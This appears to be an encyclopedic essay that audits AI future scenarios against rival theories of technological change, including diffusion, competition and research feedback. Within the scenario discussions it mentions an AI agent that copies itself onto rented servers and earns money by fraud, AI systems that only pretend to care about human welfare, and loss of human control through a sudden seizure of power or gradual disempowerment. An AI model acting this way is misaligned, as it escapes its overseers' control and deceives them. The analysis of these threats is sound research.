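# AI scenarios from rival theories of technological change

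## Theories of technological change and the test for different scenarios

A theory of technological change is a general account of why people invent and adopt technologies and why those technologies take the form they do. Economists, historians, sociologists and political scientists have produced many such theories. In *Ordering theories*, Sovacool and Hess (2017) interviewed 35 social scientists about the theories they found useful, reviewed more than two hundred works that the interviewees shared, and identified 96 theories and concepts from 22 disciplines. They selected fourteen for closer comparison and sorted them by whether each centres on agency, structure, meaning, relations or norms.

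The field's oldest dispute is largely about technological determinism, a family of claims that technology develops mostly by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Karl Marx started the modern debate by linking the hand-mill to the feudal lord and the steam-mill to the industrial capitalist. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, historians who have studied the origins of technologies generally disagree with determinism and regard technologies as social products that democracies can control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, from a weaker form, in which technology and society influence each other but technology has the greater influence.

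Anyone who describes a future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to assume something about these matters, whether or not they say so. It is harder to tell whether two such descriptions conflict or only sound different.

### The main theories

The theories that bear most directly on AI differ over which cause comes first. In military-economic adaptationism, a thesis of the political scientist Allan Dafoe, competition comes first, because military and economic rivalry limits which technologies and social arrangements survive. Theories of research feedback start with the loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Diffusion theories start with adoption, on the view that a technology changes a society only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. The economist Carlota Perez starts with investment, and divides each technological revolution into an installation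 period, led by speculative finance, and a deployment period of broad productive use.

Other theorists care less about speed than about what a technology becomes. The social construction of technology, a school of sociology, traces the outcome to the social groups with a stake in an invention. These groups dispute what the invention is for and what counts as working until the dispute stops, a point the school calls closure. The historian Thomas Hughes studied established systems such as electricity grids, which grow more resistant to change as investment, skills and interests build up around them. He called this resistance momentum. Frank Geels's transition theory also begins with the established system, which he calls the regime. It explains change by the pressure on the regime from niches (protected spaces for novelties) below it and from the landscape (wider conditions) above it.

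### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a causal story of how the present could develop into a particular future. Its writer claims only that events could unfold this way if certain causes operate, whereas a forecaster states what will happen, or how likely it is, and anyone can score that statement afterwards. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British policymakers, does not estimate how likely any of them is.

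Scenario planning is older than its use for AI. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early futurists, defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causal processes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) cites that definition and adds the criteria that practitioners apply. A scenario has to be plausible, meaning only that it can happen, and the scenarios in a set have to differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case. The paper's running example is Shell, whose planners in the early 1970s worked through one future in which oil-producing states restricted supply and another in which no crisis came. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers were already familiar with the first. The planners had prepared both futures with equal care, so this was not a successful forecast.

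Theories supply the causal explanations in a scenario. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, wrote in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* that scenarios usually rest on a consistent set of assumptions or theories about driving forces. The panel used scenarios because emissions depend on population, economic growth and technology, in a system that nobody understands well enough to predict. It also distinguished normative scenarios, which work out the route to an end that the writer hopes for or dreads, from descriptive ones, which follow causes forward to wherever they lead. Scenarios derived from a theory are descriptive.

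### General-purpose technologies and diffusion

Comparisons between AI and steam or electricity rest on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy, which keeps improving, and which prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these features in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. The last feature, which they call innovational complementarity, is the most important. It means that an advance in the general technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. A better electric motor, for instance, gives machine-tool designers more options.

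Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, appears to be a general-purpose technology. *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?*, a 2025 study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed the early evidence and found signs of all three features. But the label leaves more unsettled than people on either side tend to assume. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) also describe a second class, "inventions in the method of invention", which make research and development itself more efficient. Both classes raise productivity growth for a long time, whereas the effect of an ordinary innovation fades once its market is full. AI could belong to both classes, the first of which directs attention to slow adoption throughout the economy and the second to the laboratory.

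Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, including the changes in work and organisation that it requires. A firm can take decades to reorganise around a tool it has bought. Arvind Narayanan divides the path from invention to use into four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter he writes with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. New methods (large language models) come first, followed by products (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps with AI) and adaptation (software that fits itself closely to each person). Only the last two stages count as diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limits. Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions may hardly change at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping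 it.

### The five test questions

A theory's trajectory for AI consists of its answers to five questions.

1. How fast do people deploy AI? The release of a stronger model does not answer this. The evidence lies in use: how many organisations have rebuilt their work around AI, and how much they let it do unattended.
2. Do countries and firms converge on the same kind of AI? The Government Office for Science notes that China has become the leader in open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. If competition forces everyone towards whatever works best, national specialities of that sort should fade. If local interests and institutions matter more, they may last.
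3. Who controls it? Control means the power to direct, correct or stop AI systems. A few companies might hold it, or a government, or a wide public of users, and in some scenarios people lose it altogether.
4. What does a crisis change? After a serious accident, a war or a financial crash, development may return to its old course or turn for good. Jedlička criticises AI scenarios that extend present trends on exactly this ground, because single catastrophic events have sometimes altered a society's path permanently.
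5. Where does safety come from? One answer is alignment, the training of AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. Others look outside the system, to regulation, liability, human checks or the caution of customers.

The questions are easier to separate than the broader accounts that combine them. Narayanan and Kapoor say in AI as Normal Technology that their case about the economy (better AI will not by itself remove the barriers to adoption) and their case about safety (people can control AI without first aligning it) rest on largely different arguments, so a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. They also warn that combining their outlook with its main rival is likely to produce contradictions. The two remarks are compatible, but together they mean that a theory's answer to each question needs separate support.

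### When two scenarios diverge

Two scenarios diverge when, from the same starting point and AI capabilities, they predict observations that cannot both occur.

Scenarios must assume the same AI capabilities to be comparable, because the effects of capability are commonly confused with those of other factors. In the Government Office for Science set, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030 in "Slow Burn" and outperforms experts at virtually all of them in "Take-Off". Society fares very differently in the two scenarios, but the gap in capability might explain the whole difference, and then we would learn nothing from comparing them about how technologies and societies affect each other. Theories of research make predictions about capability itself, so their scenarios need to share the same capabilities only at the point where they diverge. The speed of improvement after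 that point is one of the outcomes to compare.

The observations also need a place, a date and something to measure, because statements as broad as "AI transforms work" and "AI spreads gradually" may both be true of the same decade. A scenario's tone doesn't help to distinguish it either, since a cheerful and a gloomy writer may describe identical events. Avin (2024) remarks in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that imagined AI futures tend towards utopia and dystopia, and that these extremes take attention away from the large space between them.

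The best-documented pair that differs mainly in tone consists of the opening years of two works from April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland, with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario which they called concrete but highly uncertain and which leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity. In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term, and to their surprise they failed to find any. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* records what they share. Until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper, both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When AI automates one part of research, some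 other part becomes the bottleneck, so that progress quickens without exploding, and industries hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. If one of those shared expectations fails, both accounts suffer and neither gains on the other. (The agreement has a blurred edge: the *AI 2027* group thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.)

Two more scenarios from the Government Office for Science do diverge. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" assume the same AI, which matches most humans at most cognitive tasks and beats them in certain domains. In the first, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, labour markets adapt and many new roles appear. In the second, firms push people out of the loop for most tasks, widespread job losses follow, and the profits largely go abroad. The Office says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and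 that the real future will mix them, which is reasonable for the world as a whole. But in one country in one year, people cannot be both in the loop and out of it for most tasks, and a survey of workplaces could establish which is true. The two scenarios lack a theory, however. The Office combined different settings of six uncertainties, including adoption and global cooperation, so the scenarios show that one level of capability is compatible with opposite outcomes but do not explain what would cause either.

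### Rival and complementary theories

Two theories are rivals when they give incompatible answers to the same question at the same scale. They are complementary when both answers can be true, and many theories that seem to conflict are in fact complementary.

The theories often answer different questions. One may explain the pace of change, another its direction (which designs win, and for what purposes), and a third who ends up in control. Perez's account of speculative finance concerns timing, so it can be true regardless of which social groups decide what an AI assistant is for. Even two theories of pace may be compatible if they describe the speed of different processes. Laboratories could improve AI very quickly while hospitals and courts took decades to absorb it. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

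Theories that seem to conflict can also differ in the scale they describe. A sociologist who studies how a firm chose a design may find that it could easily have chosen another, while a historian who studies several centuries finds states adopting much the same weapons. Both may be right, as Dafoe has argued about determinism and its critics.

Complementary theories become rivals when a proponent of one claims that its cause overrides the other's. The two camps become rivals in this way after the years on which they agree. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the thesis that advanced AI, once it exists, will be slow to diffuse. The project's members expect progress to accelerate dramatically when AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks, such as the need for real-world data, lie outside the systems and that better technical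 design cannot remove them. If AI becomes able to do all of AI research, the two accounts cannot both be right about the following few years. The camps also disagree on the fifth question. According to Asterisk, the *AI 2027* group thinks that controls other than alignment will be enough for weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such controls throughout.

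### The same ending from different causes

Two scenarios can reach the same end state and still differ, because the incompatible observations may come along the way. Labels for end states don't show this difference. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, positions its five AI scenarios by the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and two stories could share a position for unrelated reasons. Abdelwahed and colleagues make the same point about Shell, noting that many paths could lead to each final state in their version of the exercise.

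The path to an outcome matters because it affects which policies will work. Suppose that by 2035 AI has changed the economy very little. Capabilities may have stalled, or they may have kept rising while organisations failed to use them. A government that wanted faster growth would fund research in the first case. In the second, more research money would achieve little, and the government would do better to reform procurement, professional licensing and training. People do confuse the two causes. When OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the normal-technology thesis surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their argument had never depended on capabilities stalling.

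Loss of human control is a more serious example. In older scenarios, AI systems seize power suddenly. Jedlička contrasts these with recent accounts of gradual disempowerment, such as that of Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which employers replace workers with AI, AI-made content fills the culture, and states come to run on AI without democratic participation, until institutions no longer serve human interests. Humanity loses control in both scenarios, but they call for different policies. Governments would guard against a sudden seizure by testing models before release, securing data centres and watching for secret leaps in capability. Those measures would do little against gradual disempowerment, which requires no attack and could proceed while every model passed its tests. The useful policies in that case concern people's economic bargaining power and their place in government.

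Jedlička doubts that the gradual scenario would run so smoothly, because it includes feedback that reinforces the decline but omits the opposition one would expect from people who are losing their livelihoods and their say. This objection comes from a theory of social change, and one way to test it is to look for organised resistance that alters how employers and states use AI. If such resistance is what stops the decline, a government that suppresses it to speed up deployment would allow the decline to continue.

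## Methods for building scenarios from theory, and the AI scenario sets so far

Most scenario writers start from a few large uncertainties, such as economic growth or the price of oil, and work out what would happen under each combination. Fewer start from a theory of how technology and society change. Their work is useful for building AI scenarios, partly because it shows how easily a writer can think two scenarios rest on different theories when only their stories differ.

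### Two transport futures from one theory

Elzen, Geels and colleagues (2002), in *Socio-Technical Scenarios as a tool for Transition Policy*, listed six faults in the older methods. Forecasters relied too much on numbers, assumed that the future would resemble the past, and studied single topics without the system around them. They treated buyers as identical people with fixed tastes who respond to price and performance, and they gave each technology its own learning curve as if no other technology affected it. The sixth fault was "macro-bias", in which broad conditions such as growth, environmental awareness and the oil price determine everything at lower levels, which makes the results unsurprising and nearly tautological. For example, a writer who assumes expensive oil and strong environmental feeling will conclude that people drive less without learning how that change happened.

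They proposed an alternative, the sociotechnical scenario, which is a story in which every development has to follow a pattern the theory describes. The theory is Geels's account of niches, regime and landscape, and the patterns come from past transitions. In hybridisation, for instance, two technologies merge, as the petrol engine and the electric motor did in the hybrid car. In the "sailing ship effect", the makers of an old technology improve it because a new one threatens them. The story can include any development that the theory makes plausible in the circumstances.

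Elzen and his co-authors wrote two futures for passenger transport up to 2050, both in the past tense, so that readers would judge whether the story was plausible rather than object that something else might happen. In "High Tech Individual Mobility", governments deal with each problem of the car separately. California forces manufacturers to market hybrids, which then spread through competition and fuel taxes. Congestion persists despite road pricing, and from about 2040 motorways have lanes where cars steer themselves. People still own cars, and carbon dioxide emissions fall by at least 80%. In "Customised mobility", city governments experiment from the beginning with small electric cars for hire, car-sharing and stations where travellers change between kinds of transport. Car ownership falls drastically by 2050 and emissions come close to zero.

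The first decade is much the same in both futures, and governments use fuel taxes and road pricing in both. In the first future, though, drivers have no good alternative when the charges rise, so they pay. In the second, the charges come after cities have tried out alternatives and the public has noticed them.

But why do cities experiment in one future and not in the other? The theory gives no reason, and Elzen and colleagues simply endow the second set of cities with more determination. Transition theory is therefore compatible with both the survival of the private car and its demise, and neither outcome would count against it. What the theory does supply is a conditional prediction, that heavy charges transform transport only where alternatives have already had a trial. A comparison of cities could test that. (Neither story has a long-range battery car in it. The long-distance vehicles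 of 2050 run on fuel cells or gas.)

### One model under three worldviews

van Asselt and Rotmans (1996), in *Uncertainty in perspective*, kept one model and varied the beliefs that went into it. They took three worldviews. Hierarchists believe that nature tolerates disturbance within limits, and they want to control it. Egalitarians think nature fragile and want to prevent harm, while individualists think it robust and expect people to adapt. In a model of world population, each worldview supplied its own range of values for the quantities that demographers could not settle, such as how far family planning lowers the birth rate.

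Van Asselt and Rotmans first ran the model with policies that matched the world, a combination they called a utopia. Population stabilised at about 8.5 billion in the hierarchist and egalitarian versions and grew to 14.2 billion in the individualist one. The United Nations projections of the time all showed population levelling off, but they concluded that the science did not justify saying so this firmly.

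Van Asselt and Rotmans then tested each policy in a world that worked differently from what its designers believed, and called these combinations dystopias. Hierarchist policy, which concentrates on family planning, led to 15 billion people in an individualist world. Egalitarian policy, which concentrates on education and legislation, led to overshoot and collapse in a hierarchist world. Individualist policy, which leaves fertility to the market, led to a stable population of around 11 billion in a mismatched world, which they did not consider risky. They found a mix of family planning and education promising for anyone who believes in limits to population growth, whether hierarchist or egalitarian.

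The same crossing works for theories of AI. Suppose a government expects slow adoption and so relies on retraining schemes and the existing regulators of medicine, finance and transport. If AI instead speeds up its own development, those regulators will write rules for systems that are already obsolete. A government that expects AI to speed up its own development might confine advanced research to a few guarded laboratories. If adoption is slow instead, that government will have concentrated control over AI to prevent an explosion of capability that was not coming, and will have done little about the ordinary failures of AI in hospitals and banks. A policy that is tolerable under both theories may be better than the ideal policy for either.

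The three worldviews in the population study could share a model because they disagreed about quantities in it. AI scenarios lack this advantage because theories of technological change often disagree about what belongs in the model at all. For example, a sociologist's account of how groups come to agree on what an invention is for has no obvious place in an equation for the speed of research.

### Counting scenarios by their outcomes

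Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built in 2026, decides mechanically whether two scenarios are different by comparing how they end. An analyst describes the starting situation, the events that can happen and what each actor wants, then picks a few "drivers", the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another. The program searches all chains of events up to a set length and returns one story for each combination of final driver values it can reach. A war followed by a split in the oil cartel therefore counts as the same scenario as the split followed by the war.

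The researchers tried the program on two subjects. They started it from the situation on 1 January 2021, allowed five events per story, and compared the results with what had happened by 1 January 2026. The first subject was war among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries make 15 pairs, and the drivers were whether each pair ended up at war. The program found eight outcomes, and five pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of those pairs did fight: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States) did not, and neither did any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

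The starting data already marked three of the 15 pairs as hostile and four as tense, and those seven included all three wars. The program narrowed the seven pairs to five. Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would catch all three wars only about 2% of the time, but that is a poor baseline because nobody with the starting data would pick at random.

Each pair of the three wars overlapped in time, but the program found only the overlap between Iran's two wars. Its story of the war between Russia and Ukraine used all five events it was allowed, leaving no room for a second war. When allowed seven events, it did find Russia and Ukraine at war at the same time as Iran and the United States. The five-event story was also strange, with Ukraine appealing to Iran for support and threatening Russia before Russia attacks.

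The second subject was shipping through the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and the port of Baltimore. The drivers for each route were whether it closed, whether ships diverted, and whether a manufacturer that depended on it stopped a production line. The program returned three outcomes per route, twelve in all. Three came true, one each at Suez, Panama and Baltimore, and eight did not. The researchers left out the twelfth, the *Ever Given*'s blockage of Suez in 2021, because they had used it to set the program's thresholds.

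No story had a factory stopping, but in January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin all halted European plants after attacks in the Red Sea delayed their supplies. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two draws on its stock of parts. That makes six events, and a story could have only five. The program correctly had ships diverting from the Panama Canal, but it had a blockage as the cause and sent the ships through the Strait of Magellan. The real cause was drought, and the shipping company Maersk sent one service's cargo across Panama by rail, an option the model did not include.

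Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison as a retrospective illustration, not a standalone test, which is fair because they assembled the model after the events. The Panama and Ukraine cases also show a weakness in the rule for testing theories. Because the rule is based only on endings, a story with the right ending for the wrong reasons counts as a success. If the only driver were whether people still control AI in 2040, the program would merge a sudden seizure of power with gradual disempowerment, although the two call for different policies. The remedy is to include the observations along the way as drivers too, each with a date.

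### How scenarios distort probabilities

Polyscene does not rank its scenarios by likelihood, and there is good reason not to, because working through a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described experiments in which he asked specialists how likely various futures were for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. They answered before and after working through detailed scenarios of how each future might come about. Afterwards, they rated many of the futures as more likely, including ones that excluded each other, so the probabilities added up to well over 100%.

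People find an outcome easier to believe once they can picture a route to it, and a scenario exercise gives them many routes. In Tetlock's experiments, this effect was strongest among the experts he calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and made better forecasts in the rest of his research. "Hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, tended to dismiss any story that did not fit it. The open-mindedness that scenario planners try to encourage can therefore also make people easier to sway. The experiments show that a detailed story about AI can feel more probable than a sketchy one merely because of its detail. Scenarios may still be useful, since a planner may want to prepare for unlikely events.

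### A five-step procedure

These results suggest a way to derive AI scenarios from theories and to count how many really differ.

1. State the mechanism. The writer names what drives change and, if the theory permits several outcomes, the condition that selects one of them. The transport scenarios lacked such a condition for the behaviour of cities.
2. Fix a common starting point. All the scenarios begin at the same date with the same AI capabilities, and they face the same outside shocks. If one story has a terrible accident in it and another doesn't, the accident may explain the whole difference.
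3. Answer the five test questions from the mechanism alone. A theory of investment may have nothing to say about where safety comes from. The answer then stays blank, because a writer who fills it with common sense will end up testing common sense.
4. Look for incompatible predictions. Each must be specific enough to check, and it has to follow from the mechanism. A lucky experiment or a president's change of heart that the writer added to move the plot along does not qualify.
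5. Merge scenarios that have none. The two transport futures would become a single trajectory with a fork in it.

The last step discards information that a government may need. A war and an armed standoff may both follow from the same theory of competition, but a defence ministry should still prepare for each. The procedure counts disagreements between theories, which is a different task from planning for emergencies.

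### An audit of one AI scenario set

*The future of AI*, from a 2025 project by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The two headline variables are speed and concentration, but the think tank says it began with 25 parameters and reduced them to nine yes-or-no parameters, which have 512 possible combinations. It discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

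Two of the nine parameters concern capability: whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks, and whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another two concern safety, namely guardrails against misuse and an alignment method that still works when people can no longer check the system's output. The remaining five describe competition between developers and between states, including how far the United States leads China, whether powerful open-weight models are available, and whether a binding international agreement exists.

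None of the nine is about how fast organisations adopt AI. The longer list included "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion weekly users, but the Centre dropped it as "downstream", on the grounds that the number of users depends on capability, safety and competition among developers. It dropped job losses for a similar reason. Treating adoption as downstream implies a theory of technological change that diffusion theorists dispute. They hold that adoption has causes of its own, which better AI does not remove.

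The stories follow the same theory. In "Plateau", where progress stalls, firms take years to integrate AI. In "Take-off", adoption is faster than in any earlier technological revolution because the agents fit themselves into existing software. Real-world friction is the main bottleneck in late 2028, and by 2030 AI systems run entire organisations. Very capable AI spreads slowly in two of the ten endings, "Unstable pause" and "Multipolar world", but only because governments restrict its release or commercial use. Narayanan and Kapoor roughly expect firms and hospitals to have access to such systems but take decades to make use of them, which happens in none of the endings.

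Another of the Centre's filters removed every combination with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research. The Centre reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the exponential gains that such research brings. This assumes that competition depends on research feedback. Someone who thinks rivalry comes first would expect states to race for much smaller advantages, and would keep those combinations. The Centre also left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It did not think them unlikely, but it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

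The five scenarios also fail the second step, because their AI capabilities differ. In the Centre's estimates, the computing power behind the largest training run grows at a base rate of 2.5 times a year in "Plateau" and 3.5 times in "Take-off". The theoretical difference between these two scenarios is real but limited. Both represent the same theory, whose central claim about research feedback holds in one and fails in the other, much like a population model run with two settings for family planning.

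The Centre's "Diplomacy" and "Arms race" scenarios make a better comparison, because both have a growth rate of 3.25 and AI research becomes automated at the same pace in both until 2027. In "Diplomacy", an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers, makes about $140,000, mostly by fraud, and frightens the public so much that the United States and China later agree to restrict the release of advanced models. In "Arms race", Chinese spies steal an American company's models, American officials keep quiet about the theft, and the United States later refuses a Chinese offer of a pause because neither side could verify it.

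Each story has its own shock, so a reader cannot tell whether the politics differ or whether an escaped AI simply alarms people more than a theft does. Putting the Nova incident into both stories would solve this. If competition dominates, the two governments should hide such an incident or cite it as a reason to go faster. If public alarm can override competition, they should accept limits that require them to give something up and that can be checked. These predictions cannot both be true of the same governments in the same year, so the stories would diverge because the theories disagree about what a crisis changes.

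The endings are a different matter. Each pair shares a main story up to a fork, and the forks turn on quite different things.

| Scenario | Its two endings | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | Whether one enormous training run succeeds |
| Big AI | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | Whether a European company can compete with the American giants |
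| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | Whether researchers learn to detect and correct deceptive AI |
| Arms race | Hot war; Multipolar world | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Whether the AI systems care about human welfare or only pretend to |

Most of these are technical luck or one leader's decision. "Hot war" and "Multipolar world" describe very different years for people in Taiwan, but the same theory of rivalry fits both, so the fifth step merges them. The exception is "Big AI", whose opening assumptions include "insurmountable barriers for newcomers". In "Silicon blackmail" the barriers hold, and American firms can threaten to leave Europe without fear of a competitor. In "The agent economy" a European newcomer trains a model that rivals theirs. Europe's AI market in 2028 would show whether large technology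 firms can entrench themselves beyond challenge or whether public money and local demand can break their hold.

The two endings of "Take-off" are incompatible, but the people in the story cannot tell them apart until early 2032, when drones assassinate political and corporate leaders around the world. Until then, most safety researchers believe that alignment has been solved. The Centre also gives both endings identical scores for research automation from 2029 onwards. Such a difference is almost useless as a test unless somebody finds a way to examine the systems' goals directly.

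By this count, the ten endings contain about three disagreements between theories of change: whether research feedback works, whether an accident can override rivalry between states, and whether newcomers can dislodge dominant firms. The number depends on judgement, and another auditor might count "Licensed utopia" separately because its treaty lasts. The set is also not fully independent of *AI 2027*, despite its different format. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the Centre's advisers, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper bound for its own, so agreement between the two is weak evidence for either.

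Restoring adoption as a tenth parameter would double the number of combinations to 1,024. The new combinations would include a world in which AI does most AI research, anyone may buy the results, and the economy has hardly changed.

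## Theory: competition sets the direction

Many people think competition makes advanced AI inevitable. They argue that a firm or country that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't, so everyone eventually uses the same machines. This argument combines two claims, one with better evidence than the other. The first is that inventions can come only in a certain order, and the second is that rivalry forces people to use an invention once it exists.

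### A fixed order of inventions

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) took up Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill. He believed that technology develops in a fixed sequence, so any society that pursues productive technology has to master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, steam before hydroelectricity, and electricity before nuclear power.

He offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, a pattern tested statistically in later sections. Technology seems to make no leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict roughly what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years, which would make little sense if inventions came at random.

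He thought two constraints explained the pattern. Inventors cannot build what nobody yet understands or what industry is unable to make. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam toy in antiquity, but steam power had to wait for a machine-tool industry, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston closely to a cylinder. Many industries also have to change together, which takes capital that a society accumulates slowly.

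Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies on the question and claimed only that his case was plausible. His evidence shows that inventions have prerequisites, which is less than he wanted to show. Nobody can skip a necessary step, but two inventions with the same prerequisites could come in either order, and one of them might never come. In a footnote he quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who found 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. He took such clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, and they probably do. But the count also means that flight could become possible at a predictable time without its prerequisites determining what kind of flying machine people would build.

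Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply a much bolder version of this theory to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but never keep it from the valley floor. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They, too, cite simultaneous discovery: Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. They estimate that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Their most striking example is Mexico, which had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, he found irrigation, cities on a street grid, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, much as in Spain.

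Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies with the same society and a different invention. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. He doubts that a lack of draught animals explains this, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded them instead of harnessing them. The ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. (Luke Drago co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, so both sides have a product to defend.)

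These cases refute the claim that people everywhere invent and use the same things in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the claim about competition, because the Aztecs could manage without carts as long as their neighbours had none either.

### Why rivals adopt what works

Heilbroner partly explained why machines change societies. A steam-mill needs unskilled workers in one place at fixed hours, and managers to supervise them, but it does not determine who owns the mill. The Soviet Union used much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so he thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. He called this "soft determinism" and applied it mainly to Western society since 1700, where markets determined which inventions spread and governments had little control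 over the results. He expected technology to keep this influence until public control over it was far stronger than in 1967.

Dafoe later tried to identify what drives technological change. He began by clarifying the term "technological determinism", because scholars mostly used it to dismiss one another's claims. His typology separates the idea that technology tends to develop autonomously from the idea that it tends to shape society. Someone can believe one without the other. Four determinist claims come up in arguments about AI, and different evidence would count against each.

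| Tendency | Claim | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Inventions need predecessors | Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues, Drago | A society with power stations but no metalworking |
| Autonomy | There is only one order | Barnett and colleagues; Heilbroner, more cautiously | Isolated societies that took different orders |
| Shaping society | Machines impose a way of organising work | Heilbroner | The same machines under quite different organisation |
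| Shaping society | Competition forces people to adopt what works | Dafoe, Barnett and colleagues | A rival that refuses a decisive technology and prospers |

Dafoe's own thesis, military-economic adaptationism, explains how competition forces societies to adopt new technologies. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled a famous remark that technology merely opens a door. He agreed with it but added that military and economic competition "forces us through". His argument has four steps.

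1. A new technology makes possible some new way of fighting, producing or governing. Every group is free to ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that gives it an advantage.
3. Pressure from that group reaches the others, which either adopt the technology or lose resources to the group that has it.
4. After enough rounds, the surviving groups have the competitive technology and the institutions that go with it, whether or not anyone wanted them.

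Dafoe treats this as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which technologies and social arrangements vary and some are selected over others. The path is fairly predictable if armies and markets do the selecting. If selection depends instead on the preferences of particular social groups, the result looks more like the one described by constructivists, the sociologists who hold that people shape technology.

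This is also why both views can be right at different scales. A firm or a village can hold out for years, but over a continent and a century such choices either spread or stop mattering because the people who made them have lost out to competitors. But "large scale" has no fixed boundary. If a country keeps AI out of its courts for twenty years, a determinist can say that twenty years is a short time, so testing the thesis requires specifying the period in advance.

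### Technologies that people have refused

Societies sometimes reject useful technologies. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country allows human cloning on any scale. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil and gas did the same job. Many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which also had no substitute, and the attempt collapsed within five years. They grant that cloning looks like a real exception, but any competitive benefit from it would take decades or centuries to appear.

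They put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons because a machine could in principle do any task. They point out that a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms on their own. But nuclear weapons only partly fit this argument. Only nine states have them, and many others with the industry to build them rely on an ally's arsenal or a treaty instead. Competition forced the main rivals to arm but left other states a good deal of choice.

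According to Drago, whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people will pay for. Fossil fuels had no good competitor until governments subsidised renewable energy through its unprofitable years and growing production brought down the price of solar power. He wants to do the same for AI that assists people. His candidates include models trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person, narrow scientific tools, and cheap systems that small groups can run on their own computers. He admits he cannot guarantee success and thinks developers should start while ordinary people still have money to spend. Another of his examples, the race to the Moon, supports the opposing view, since the two superpowers funded it because they were competing.

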